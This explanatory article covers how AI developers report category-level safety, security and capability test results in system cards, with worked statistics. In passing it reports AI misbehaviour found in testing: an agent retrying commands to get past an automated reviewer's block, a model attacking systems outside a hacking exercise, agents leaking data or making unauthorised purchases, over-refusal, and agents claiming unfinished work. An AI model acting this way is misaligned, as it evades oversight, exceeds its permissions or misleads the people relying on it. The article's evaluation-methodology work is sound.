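# Category-level safety and security results in the pre-release testing of AI models

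## What a category-level result is

A category-level result is an AI model's score on one category of test prompts, meaning a group of prompts that fall under the same policy or concern the same kind of harm, such as self-harm, extremism or hacking. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these tests before they release a model and publish the scores, usually in a table with a row for each category and a column for each model. A typical score is the safe-response rate, the share of responses that did not break the developer's policy. The table normally includes the model that the new one will replace. A regression is a drop in score from the old model to the new one on the same test.

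### Between training and release

A training run ends with a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. The developer's staff test it, sometimes alongside outside specialists, and the developer can respond to the results by training the model further or putting protections around it. Protections trained into the model are model-level safeguards, and those around it, such as a classifier (a separate program) that blocks certain responses, are system-level safeguards. Developers often test with the system-level safeguards off, so a published score may describe the model alone rather than the product.

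*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests that SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological risks from AI, ran before OpenAI released the model on 17 November 2026. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. With the classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. Earlier pre-release checkpoints had refused all such requests. Updated launch candidates arrived on 6 November, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request with the classifiers still off, and SecureBio submitted its final report on 13 November. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the gap was in one layer of protection, the model's own refusals. SecureBio still thought that layer important, because an attacker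 may get round a classifier with a jailbreak (a prompt built to make a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse), and a developer may switch the classifier off for trusted users.

Developers can release a model in stages. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview in June, after several weeks of looking for weaknesses, with general release to follow. The stages start earlier for a riskier model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to go through tests of its alignment, meaning whether it does what its operators intend, and then a period of restricted use before OpenAI's own staff could use it widely for coding.

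Developers publish the results alongside the model in a system card, which some call a model card, that reports the model's testing and safeguards. OpenAI collects its cards, including those for image generators and minor updates, on its *Deployment safety* website. The scores inform the decision to release a model but don't determine it. Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, quotes OpenAI calling them "one part of our decision-making about model safety and deployment". Developers can also revise a card after publishing it. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised the model's scores on a health test on 22 September because it had misconfigured the test.

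### Why developers report by category

Each category has its own policy and often its own remedy. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), scores fell significantly in two categories, sexual content and gore. For sexual content, the company cited a system-level safeguard that keeps graphic erotic material from users. For gore, it cited only extra protections for users it believes are under 18. A single overall score would not have shown which protection to examine.

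An overall score can also fall while the model improves. Suppose a developer tests a model on 900 easy prompts and 100 hard ones, then tests its successor on a new set with 500 of each:

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 99% of 900 | 80% of 100 | 97.1% |
| Successor | 99.5% of 500 | 85% of 500 | 92.25% |

The successor does better than the old model on both easy and hard prompts, but its overall score is almost five points lower, only because hard prompts went from a tenth of the test to half of it. The old model would have scored 89.5% on the new test, and the successor would have scored 98.05% on the old one. Statisticians call this effect Simpson's paradox.

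In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI said that its recent models scored close to perfect on its standard prompts, so those prompts no longer gave a useful signal, and that it would soon publish results only for a harder set. A single score plotted across that change would seem to show a sharp drop in safety that had not happened.

Even when the prompts stay the same, an average can hide a loss or a lack of progress in one category behind a gain in another. OpenAI's card for the ChatGPT Images 2.5 generators reports both an overall rate and a rate for each policy. For the Flare generator, the overall share of test prompts that ended with the user seeing an unsafe image fell from 1.64% to 1.41%. The rate halved for sexual images but stayed at 0.36% for hate and 1.93% for violence and gore. The GPT-5.5 Instant card gives no overall figure, but an unweighted average of its eight categories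 would fall from about 0.90 to 0.86, which would hide a 16-point drop in the score for gore and a 3-point rise in the score for nonviolent illicit behaviour.

Categories also differ in severity. Averaging them requires deciding how many gory stories are as serious as one sexual response about a child, and a plain mean counts them equally without anyone having made that decision. However, splitting the results makes each score more subject to chance, because each category has fewer prompts than the whole test.

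### Three kinds of test in one card

A higher score can be better in one part of a system card and worse in another, because cards mix tests of behaviour, resistance to attack and dangerous skill.

Behaviour tests, which include those for self-harm, hate and gore, measure how a model responds to harmful requests. A high rate of safe responses is a good sign, but a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so developers also measure over-refusal, which is how often the model declines legitimate requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

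In tests of resistance, the tester plays an adversary and attacks the model with jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, to divert it from the user's task. One such test used known attacks that arrive through connectors (links to outside services). GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.992 on it, compared with 0.561 for GPT-5.1 Instant. A higher score is better here too, but it only measures resistance to the attacks the testers tried.

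Skill tests measure how good a model is at dangerous work. One of OpenAI's tests is a "cyber range", a series of break-ins on an imitation computer network. GPT-5.5 Instant completed 10 of the 13 scenarios, and the stronger GPT-5.5 Thinking completed 12. A high score on such a test may be a warning. Developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous skill at which their own frameworks require stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls two of its levels High and Critical. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of the company's Instant models that it treated as High in cybersecurity, and GPT-6 Astra was its first model of any line to reach Critical. A high score is not necessarily a bad sign, though, because the people who repair software need the same skills. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI judged that those models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks.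 "Worse at security" can therefore mean several different things.

Developers also test behaviour and skill under different conditions. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for that August's updates, OpenAI reports measuring behaviour at the models' lowest reasoning setting, which accounts for most use, and skill at the highest, to find the upper limit of their abilities. A refusal is a success in a behaviour test on harmful requests, but in a skill test it leaves the model's knowledge unmeasured. SecureBio therefore excludes refused questions from its knowledge scores, and for one biology test of GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI gives a second score that counts every refusal as correct.

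The kinds of result are easy to confuse in cybersecurity, which appears under more than one of them in the same card. On challenging cyber prompts from real use, GPT-5.5 Instant had a safe-response rate of 0.978 and GPT-5.5 Thinking had a rate of 0.928. On the cyber range, GPT-5.5 Instant passed 77% of scenarios and GPT-5.5 Thinking passed 92%. Instant is the less dangerous model by both measures, even though its number is higher than Thinking's in the first table and lower in the second.

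### Safety and security

Safety means that the model does no harm. Security concerns attacks, which can involve a model in three ways. A person can use the model to attack something else, for instance by having it write code to break into a bank. The model can itself attack a system by entering it without authorisation. Or someone can attack the model, by putting a prompt injection on a web page or stealing its checkpoint.

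OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra covers all of these. The company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model, whether caused by human misuse or by the model's misalignment. It encrypted the checkpoints and reported better resistance to prompt injection than in GPT-5.6 Sol. The distinctions are loose in practice. A jailbreak is an attack on the model, usually made so that the attacker can use the model to attack something else. If the attack succeeds and hurts someone, safety has failed too. Security results therefore appear in every part of a card. Refusing to write malware counts as behaviour, ignoring a planted instruction as resistance, and solving a hacking exercise as skill.

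### One row of a published table

The behaviour table in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, from May 2026, contains this row, with a column for each of four Instant models:

| Category | Version 5.1 | Version 5.2 | Version 5.3 | Version 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gore | 0.844 | 0.766 | 0.867 | 0.703* |

"Gore" refers to a policy against graphic or gratuitously gory content. The policy doesn't cover violent roleplay, violent ideation or help with violent acts, and OpenAI has a separate category for violent illicit behaviour. Scores for the same test appear under "violence" in earlier cards. The columns run from the oldest model to the newest. There was no GPT-5.4 Instant, so the comparison is with GPT-5.3 Instant.

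Each number is the share of responses judged safe by a grader, the model or person that decides whether a response breaks the policy. OpenAI labelled this rate "not_unsafe" in this card and had renamed it "safe completion rate" by September. A score of 0.703 means that about 70 responses in 100 passed and about 30 failed, more than double the failure rate of GPT-5.3 Instant, which was about 13 in 100.

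OpenAI selected these challenging prompts because its existing models handled them badly, and it ran them without system-level safeguards, so users would have encountered gore far less often than that rate suggests. Estimating how often violations happen in ordinary use requires representative prompts, which are sampled to resemble that use, and the resulting rates are much lower. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, OpenAI used such a sample to forecast that 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy.

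The asterisk marks a difference from GPT-5.3 Instant that is unlikely to be due to chance, according to OpenAI's significance test. Larger changes don't always get one. In the same table, the score for hate fell by 7.7 points and has no asterisk, while the score for sexual content fell by 5.1 points and has one. The model may also have changed in categories without an asterisk, but the test could not distinguish those changes from noise.

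OpenAI scored the gore prompts again for its August card. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.604, an update from later in May scored 0.797, and a June update scored 0.827. The June score is slightly above GPT-5.3 Instant's 0.812, so the regression lasted less than two months. In the May card, GPT-5.5 Instant had scored 0.703 and GPT-5.3 Instant 0.867. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and test prompts change over time and that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. The newest model in the August table, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.765, about five points below GPT-5.3 Instant in the same table. Using GPT-5.3 Instant's May score instead would make the drop look like ten points.

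## Choosing the categories and the test prompts

Before testing a model, a developer has to decide which harms to score separately and where to get the prompts. Either choice can change a result as much as testing a different model can.

### Two category schemes

OpenAI sorts disallowed content into eight categories in its cards from May to August 2026. MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops AI benchmarks, uses 12 for AILuminate, its test of chatbots from many companies. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines each of the 12 by the responses it allows and forbids. The table below gives the nearest category in each scheme for a range of subjects.

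| Subject | OpenAI | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | violent illicit behaviour | violent crimes |
| Fraud, theft, drugs | nonviolent illicit behaviour | nonviolent crimes |
| Support for extremist causes | extremism | no separate category |
| Abuse of people | hate | hate |
| Suicide and self-injury | self-harm | suicide and self-harm |
| Graphic violence | gore | no separate category |
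| Pornography and erotic chat | sexual | sexual content |
| Sexual content about children | sexual/minors | child sexual exploitation |
| Rape, sex trafficking, revenge porn | no separate category | sex-related crimes |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | no separate category | indiscriminate weapons |
| Private data, libel, copyright | no separate category | privacy; defamation; intellectual property |
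| Medical, legal, financial and electoral advice | no separate category | specialised advice |

Categories with similar names can have different rules. AILuminate's hate policy only prohibits demeaning people for sensitive personal characteristics, so a response may demean them for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history. OpenAI's hate category now includes harassment, so it also covers abuse of people for other reasons. AILuminate's guidance allows a character in a story to encourage a robbery, though the model itself may not, and it has no rule against gore. A model that writes gory fiction on request could therefore fail OpenAI's test and pass AILuminate's.

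AILuminate's category for specialised advice is unusual because a wrong response can pass. Annotators check whether medical or legal advice carries a disclaimer, but not whether it is accurate. OpenAI tests the quality of medical answers separately, with a health benchmark. MLCommons describes specialised advice and sexual content as contextual hazards, which are harmful in some products and harmless in others. A company applying the standard may leave them out.

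The category usually describes the prompt, and the model's response may fail in a different category. AILuminate's annotators mark a response as unacceptable if it breaks any of the 12 policies, even if the prompt was meant to test a different one. A low score for defamation prompts, for example, could be partly due to responses that leaked private data.

None of OpenAI's eight categories covers hacking. The company tests it elsewhere in the card, with separate cyber prompts and with the skill tests, so a reader of only the main behaviour table will learn almost nothing about security. AILuminate covers hacking only as one example of nonviolent crime, alongside money laundering, arson and labour trafficking. A model could become much more willing to help hackers without much effect on its nonviolent crime score. *Safety and Security Analysis of Large Language Models* (Akiri, Simpson and colleagues,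 2025) divides the subject more finely, with 24 categories, seven of them about security, and treats dangerous code separately from other cyber threats.

### When a boundary moves

Developers also change their categories. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) has 13 rows, including separate ones for threatening hate, non-violent hate and threatening harassment. In May 2026, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests under the name "hate" because they overlapped.

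Merging the hate and harassment tests reversed a comparison between two models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) still used separate tests, and GPT-5.4 Thinking did worse than GPT-5.2 Thinking on both. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that the failure rate rose from 2.1% to 5.7% for hate and from 19.0% to 21.0% for harassment. In July, OpenAI scored the same two models on the merged test, and GPT-5.4 Thinking did better, failing 5.7% of the time compared with 7.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

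Pooling the old prompts in fixed proportions could not have turned two losses into a gain, so something else must also have changed. Removing the overlap could have produced the gain, because prompts in both sets would no longer have counted twice. The graders, the remaining prompts or the versions of the two models may also have changed.

OpenAI changed only the name of the gore test, formerly called "violence". GPT-5.4 Thinking failed 16.9% of the prompts in March under the old name and 16.9% in July under the new one. GPT-5.2 Thinking's failure rate rose from 9.1% to 12.3%, so scores can differ even when the test stays the same. A time series built from the row labels would combine two different hate tests and treat the gore test as two separate tests.

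### Prompts that earlier models handled badly

After choosing the categories, the tester needs prompts for each one. OpenAI's standard prompts had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to perfect to be told apart. If two models score 99.6% and 99.8% on 500 prompts, for example, they differ by only one response. OpenAI replaced these prompts with a more challenging set, called Production Benchmarks, drawn from the kinds of real conversations that its earlier models handled badly. The new set leaves room for scores to rise or fall as models get better or worse.

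A harder set can become saturated too. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, every Thinking model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 got a perfect score on the challenging prompts for extremism, while the rate of extremist responses in real use went from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, then to 0.8 and then to 4.6. The earlier rates are based on very few cases (2.0 per 100,000 is about four in a sample of 200,000). The test also seems to have only about 53 prompts, because OpenAI's published extremism scores for 2026 are all multiples of 1/53. A model could easily pass all of them while failing 2% or 3% of similar prompts. OpenAI retired two of its prompt-injection tests in September 2026 because recent models had saturated them.

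Choosing prompts that a model has failed also creates a selection effect. Suppose two equally safe models, one old and one new, each fail 500 of the same 10,000 prompts, including 200 that both fail. On a test set built from the old model's 500 failures, the old model will score 0% and the new one will score 60%, since it handles 300 of the 500 properly. A set built from the new model's failures would reverse the scores. In practice, a model's responses vary from one attempt to the next, so the old model would probably pass some of the prompts on a second run, and the gap would shrink but not disappear.

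OpenAI reports in its GPT-6 Astra card that GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks. The company says it expected this because attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models.

The effect is harder to separate from real progress in the October 2025 addendum. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and it compared the August and October versions on two new sets of prompts, again built around its models' failures. The safe-response rate rose from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health and from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the chatbot), so failures fell by about 90% and 95%. OpenAI itself said the update reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. The measures differ, so the comparison is loose, but choosing prompts this way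 would produce a difference in that direction. The update probably made the model much safer, but by less than the jump from 0.273 to 0.926 suggests.

The bias is greatest when the test set was built from the failures of one of the models being compared. Comparing two models that both came after the set was built is fairer, unless the developer has trained one of them on the prompts or similar ones. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, where the prompt-injection tests came from the same data as the training examples and so could not measure resistance to new kinds of attack.

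### Representative prompts

OpenAI developed a method called deployment simulation to forecast how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. Its staff take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying information removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model writes the next response, and a grader checks it against each policy. The share of responses that fail is the forecast.

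OpenAI first included such forecasts in the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, basing them on users' conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking. It estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would not violate the harassment policy, which leaves about one violation in every 2,150 outputs. The estimate excludes the effect of system-level safeguards, so OpenAI expected users to see fewer violations. It also assumes that people will send the new model the same kinds of requests they sent the old one.

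After the release, Williams and colleagues measured a harassment rate of 634 per million in real traffic, about a third higher than the card's estimate. The same model had failed 21% of the challenging harassment prompts, or 210,000 per million, which is more than 300 times the rate in real traffic under the same policy. The card's estimate was therefore much closer to the real rate than the result on the challenging prompts was.

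The researchers also checked whether each kind of prompt could predict the direction of a change. Across three successive releases, the real rate for a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Representative prompts gave the right direction in 12 of them and challenging prompts in seven. Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were in extremism, where the models had perfect scores, so the test couldn't predict any change. Without extremism, representative prompts would be right in nine of ten cases and challenging prompts in seven, so the perfect scores account for much of the difference. In two other misses, both for help with violent wrongdoing, the challenging prompts gave the wrong direction. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for instance, the failure rate on those prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1% while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

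The forecasts were less impressive when compared with simply assuming that each rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. The simulation of GPT-5.4 was closer than that assumption for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it was no better on average. For harassment, GPT-5.2's real rate of 560 per million would have been a better guess than the card's forecast of 466, and a revised version of the simulation did worse still, at 365. The simulation was more useful for rates that had changed a lot, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about before a release. It was closer in eight of those 11 categories.

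The study's sample was also not fully representative, because it left out business customers, programmers who use the models through OpenAI's developer interface, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also note that a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. Challenging prompts are still the better way to look for such rare failures.

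Forecasts from different cards may not be comparable. OpenAI changed its simulation so much between the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards that it said it could not fairly check the earlier forecasts against real use. The fivefold difference between GPT-5.4 Thinking's 46.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns and GPT-5.6 Sol's 8.6 may therefore not reflect an improvement of that size.

Another advantage of real conversations is that models are less likely to recognise them as a test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 99–100% of the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The conventional tests were coding problems, mathematics questions and staged temptations to cheat or scheme, which are easier to recognise than challenging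 prompts taken from real chats.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

AILuminate's grades depend on the share of responses that violate its policies, so they don't penalise over-refusal. To detect it, a tester needs harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A novelist might ask how a poison would affect a character, or a programmer might ask how to "kill" a process. Plainly harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe, would be useless because almost no model refuses them. OpenAI uses legitimate requests on topics that are sensitive or easy to misinterpret, and it plots each model's helpfulness on them against its safety on harmful requests. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 on both, which OpenAI calls a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain in one without a loss in the other. GPT-6 Astra was also less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats to its answers.

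Choosing the harmless prompts also takes judgement. Under AILuminate's guidelines, annotators should assume good intentions when a request is truly ambiguous and allow general information that a search engine would return. A developer with a stricter policy would count some of the same requests as harmful, and would score refusing them as correct even though it would be a mistake under AILuminate's guidelines.

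### Longer conversations and agent tasks

AILuminate uses single prompts, each with a single response, so it doesn't test what happens when a user keeps going after a refusal. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the single-prompt format and the artificial prompts among the test's limitations. Half of the prompts imitate a naive user who asks for something harmful outright. The other half imitate someone who knows a little about AI safety and might, for example, claim to be a researcher.

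OpenAI's challenging prompts can include earlier messages, but the conversation is fixed and the grader looks only at the final response. Since early 2026 the company has also run tests in which a simulated user replies to whatever the model says, so the conversation develops differently each time. These simulated conversations cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, where problems may build up slowly. The score is the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy.

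Simulated conversations can show a regression that fixed prompts do not. In August 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. On the fixed prompts for self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.934 and the older model 0.937, which is no real difference. In the simulated conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 and the older model 0.967, a statistically significant regression. OpenAI had not seen an increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the disparity.

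A per-message score can also sound better than it is. If each message independently had a 90.1% chance of being acceptable, only about 35% of ten-message conversations would have no violations. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would raise that share, but readers can't tell from a published per-message rate how many people would get at least one bad response.

Agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, need a different kind of test because their actions may be harmful even when their final response is not. For example, an agent could send a threatening email and then write a harmless summary. OpenAI therefore grades the actions as well as the final response in its agent tests for GPT-6 Astra. Some of these tests involve ChatGPT conversations connected to outside services.

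An agent can avoid damaging a user's work by doing nothing, much as a model can avoid harmful answers by over-refusing. One of OpenAI's tests measures whether a model can finish a task without overwriting a user's work. How the newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compares with GPT-5.5 depends on whether the score includes task completion. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 on avoiding overwrites alone, but both scored 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly.

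Representative tests are particularly difficult to build for agents. An unreleased model can't be allowed to act on live systems, because it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate each tool's responses. They then showed a third model pairs of real and simulated sessions from OpenAI employees' coding work and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, that rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

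### Other languages

A model may refuse a request in English but comply with the same request in Hindi. The first release of AILuminate could not detect this because all its prompts were in English, though MLCommons planned equivalent sets in French, Hindi and Simplified Chinese. MLCommons allowed its suppliers to write prompts in any of the four languages and to translate them by machine, with people revising the translations.

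Translation makes scores easier to compare, because each language gets the same requests. But translated prompts may not sound like anything a native speaker would write, and they may miss slang or harms specific to one country. Ghosh and colleagues had 15 volunteers check samples of the prompts for realism in all four languages. The researchers applied the same policies everywhere and left regional and cultural differences for later versions.

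A random sample of real traffic contains languages in proportion to how much people use them. If 1% of conversations are in a particular language and its failure rate starts at the average, a tenfold increase in that rate would raise the overall rate by only about 9%. A tester who wants to know about less common languages has to sample them separately.

### Private and public prompts

If the prompts are public, anyone can inspect them and repeat the test, but developers can also train on them, deliberately or by accident. The model may then do well on the test without being any safer on other prompts.

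MLCommons compromises by using two sets of prompts. Developers can use the practice set to find problems, and a tenth of it is public. The official set, which determines the grades, is confidential. Each set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard, drawn at random from the same pool, so a model that did much better on the practice prompts would probably have been fitted to them. MLCommons also has prompts in reserve that it can rotate into the official set. It keeps the details of its graders secret too, since a company could otherwise use the same graders to filter its chatbot's responses and get a perfect score.

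Another reason OpenAI's production prompts are private is that they are its users' conversations. Outsiders can read the scores but cannot reproduce them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million from 2023 and 2024 whose participants had agreed to publication. They then had recent OpenAI models write new final responses and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

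For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were within a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly accurate given that the conversations were two or three years old. An outside tester could use a method like this to tell common failures from rare ones. It was less reliable for choosing between models. Williams and colleagues found that predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would do better were correct about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

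The method was much less accurate for behaviour in agent tasks, such as lying about a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Sheahan and Carroll found that the errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two messages from the user. OpenAI has not yet checked a public set of agent prompts against real use in the same way.

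## Running the model and grading its answers

Before running the model on the prompts and grading its responses, the tester decides which version of the model to use, which safeguards to leave on, what instructions to give it and how long to let it reason. Any of these choices can change the score, so two models' scores are comparable only if both models ran under the same conditions.

### Which version to test

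A developer may keep training a model until shortly before release, so some tests may be run on a checkpoint that customers never use. This led to a dispute in December 2024 over OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Readers of its system card noticed that o1 did worse on some benchmarks than o1-preview, the version it replaced. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon replied that the company had not run some of those benchmarks on the release version, and had run the tests of dangerous skills on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Roon added that those tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, rather than to show off its abilities.

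The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that an older checkpoint was unsuitable for showing that a model is not dangerous. The objection is sound, because this requires an upper limit on the model's skill, and a weaker checkpoint can only give a lower limit. Mowshowitz also concluded that, apart from the outside testers' reports, the card did not describe the released model at all. This is less certain, because Roon had only mentioned some of the benchmarks and the skill tests. OpenAI did not substantively answer Mowshowitz's questions before he published.

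In behaviour tests, whether a new model shows an improvement can depend on which earlier version it is compared with. On the challenging self-harm prompts in OpenAI's August card, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant but nine points better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 0.844. OpenAI compared it with the June version, which users were about to lose.

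Outside testers often get an earlier version of a model than the developer's staff do. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the results describe the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise stated, but xAI gave outside testers an early one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra.

### Safeguards and instructions

OpenAI runs its category tests without system-level safeguards, so the scores are usually lower than they would be for the product, and they don't measure how well the classifiers work.

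SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how large the effect of safeguards can be. The variants it tested shared one underlying checkpoint. They included an unreleased "railfree" variant, which had neither model-level nor system-level safeguards for biology. On the requests for help in evading DNA-synthesis screening, they refused at these rates:

| Variant | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Railfree | 0% |
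| Classifiers off, early variant | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated variant | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

Testers use a railfree variant to measure skill. The railfree GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on the screening task, slightly below the railfree GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. The production versions refused every request, so testers could not have measured this skill from them alone.

The settings can also differ within one card. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour towards users under 18 with the protections for that age group on, but tested its behaviour towards adults without system-level safeguards, so a higher score in the table for teenagers would not necessarily mean that the model itself handles them better than adults.

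Results also depend on the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when the system prompt included xAI's refusal policy. The published rates therefore apply to the model with those instructions, and it might behave differently in a product with other instructions.

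Changing the instructions can reverse a comparison between models. In one of xAI's tests of agents, Grok 4.1 cooperated with misuse in 24% of cases and Grok 4.20 in 18%. With system prompts that encouraged misuse, the rate was 20% for Grok 4.1 and 32% for Grok 4.20. xAI attributes Grok 4.20's worse result to its generally better ability to follow system prompts.

Clarifying a test's instructions can greatly change how a model behaves. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

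OpenAI also tested agents in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales tools, where ambiguous instructions might lead them to leak data or make unauthorised purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol caused such an outcome in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. With OpenAI's default policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%, narrowing the gap between the models from about 15 percentage points to five. The smaller gap better reflects what users will notice, because they get the policy by default.

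### Reasoning effort

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The developer or user can set how much reasoning the model does. For its August update, OpenAI tested behaviour at the lowest setting in use and skill at the highest.

More reasoning usually helps a model solve hard problems, so a skill test at a low reasoning setting might miss a dangerous ability. The effect on behaviour is harder to predict. xAI found that Grok 4 refused more precisely when it reasoned about the refusal policy, which suggests that a model might get a lower safe-response rate at a low setting than at a high one. But OpenAI's choice of setting means that its behaviour scores do not cover all users. The August update let paying users choose the reasoning effort, and those who raise it use a setting closer to the one in the skill tests than to the one in the behaviour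 table.

OpenAI runs some alignment tests at the highest effort setting. One of them measures how often an agent tries to get round the decision when an automatic reviewer blocks its action as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These figures can't be combined with safe-response rates from the lowest setting to give an overall picture of either model.

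### What the metrics mean

Developers use several metrics for similar tests:

| Metric | Definition | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-response rate | Share of responses that do not break the policy | Higher |
| Violation rate | Share of responses that break the policy | Lower |
| Refusal rate | Share of requests that the model declines | Higher for harmful requests, lower for legitimate ones |
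| Answer rate | Share of harmful requests that the model answers | Lower |
| Refusal-corrected accuracy | Share of correct answers among the questions the model did not refuse | Depends on the skill, since a high score may be a warning |

The safe-response rate and the violation rate from the same test add up to 1, so a safe-response rate of 0.97 means a violation rate of 0.03. The answer rate is similar to a violation rate, but it measures how often the model helped, not how often it did anything the policy forbids.

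xAI used the same set of prompts to test how Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 respond to harmful requests, but it called the result an "answer rate" for Grok 4 and a "violation rate" for Grok 4.20. Both rates were 0.00, though the models may have answered some of the requests, because xAI rounds to two decimal places and uses several thousand prompts. With 3,000 prompts, a model could answer 14 and still get 0.00. xAI also uses "violation rate" for an audit in which an automated tool builds scenarios to pressure the model into misbehaving. In that audit, Grok 4.20's rate for cooperating with misuse in chat was 0.14.

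Refusal rates and safe-response rates can differ because a model can respond safely without refusing. For example, a model asked how to get revenge on a colleague might suggest making a formal complaint. Other responses are harder to classify. In some of SecureBio's screening tests, GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous genetic sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio thought that this reduced the direct risk but that a user could still apply the help to something harmful. A tester who counts only refusals would record this response as a failure, but a grader with a looser policy might pass it.

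Refusal-corrected accuracy counts only the questions a model answers, so that refusals do not affect the measure of its knowledge. If a model refuses 80 of 200 biology questions and gets 72 of the other 120 right, its refusal-corrected accuracy is 72/120, or 60%. Counting refusals as wrong answers would give 36%, and counting them as correct would give 76%. On a test of practical virology, GPT-6.2 Astra's refusal-corrected score was about 61%, compared with 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio notes that such scores do not measure how much help users can get when the production safeguards are on.

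The correction makes a model's score too high if the model refuses the hardest questions. Two models may also refuse different questions, so their scores may not be based on the same questions. Using a railfree variant avoids both problems.

### Grading one response or all of them

When a test conversation includes several responses from the model, the score also depends on which ones the grader checks. OpenAI checks only the last response in its fixed conversations but every response in its simulated ones. Suppose a model has ten conversations and writes ten responses in each. In three of the conversations, one response before the last breaks the policy. Checking only the last responses gives a safe-response rate of 100%, and checking all of them gives 97%. If one bad response fails the whole conversation, 70% of the conversations pass.

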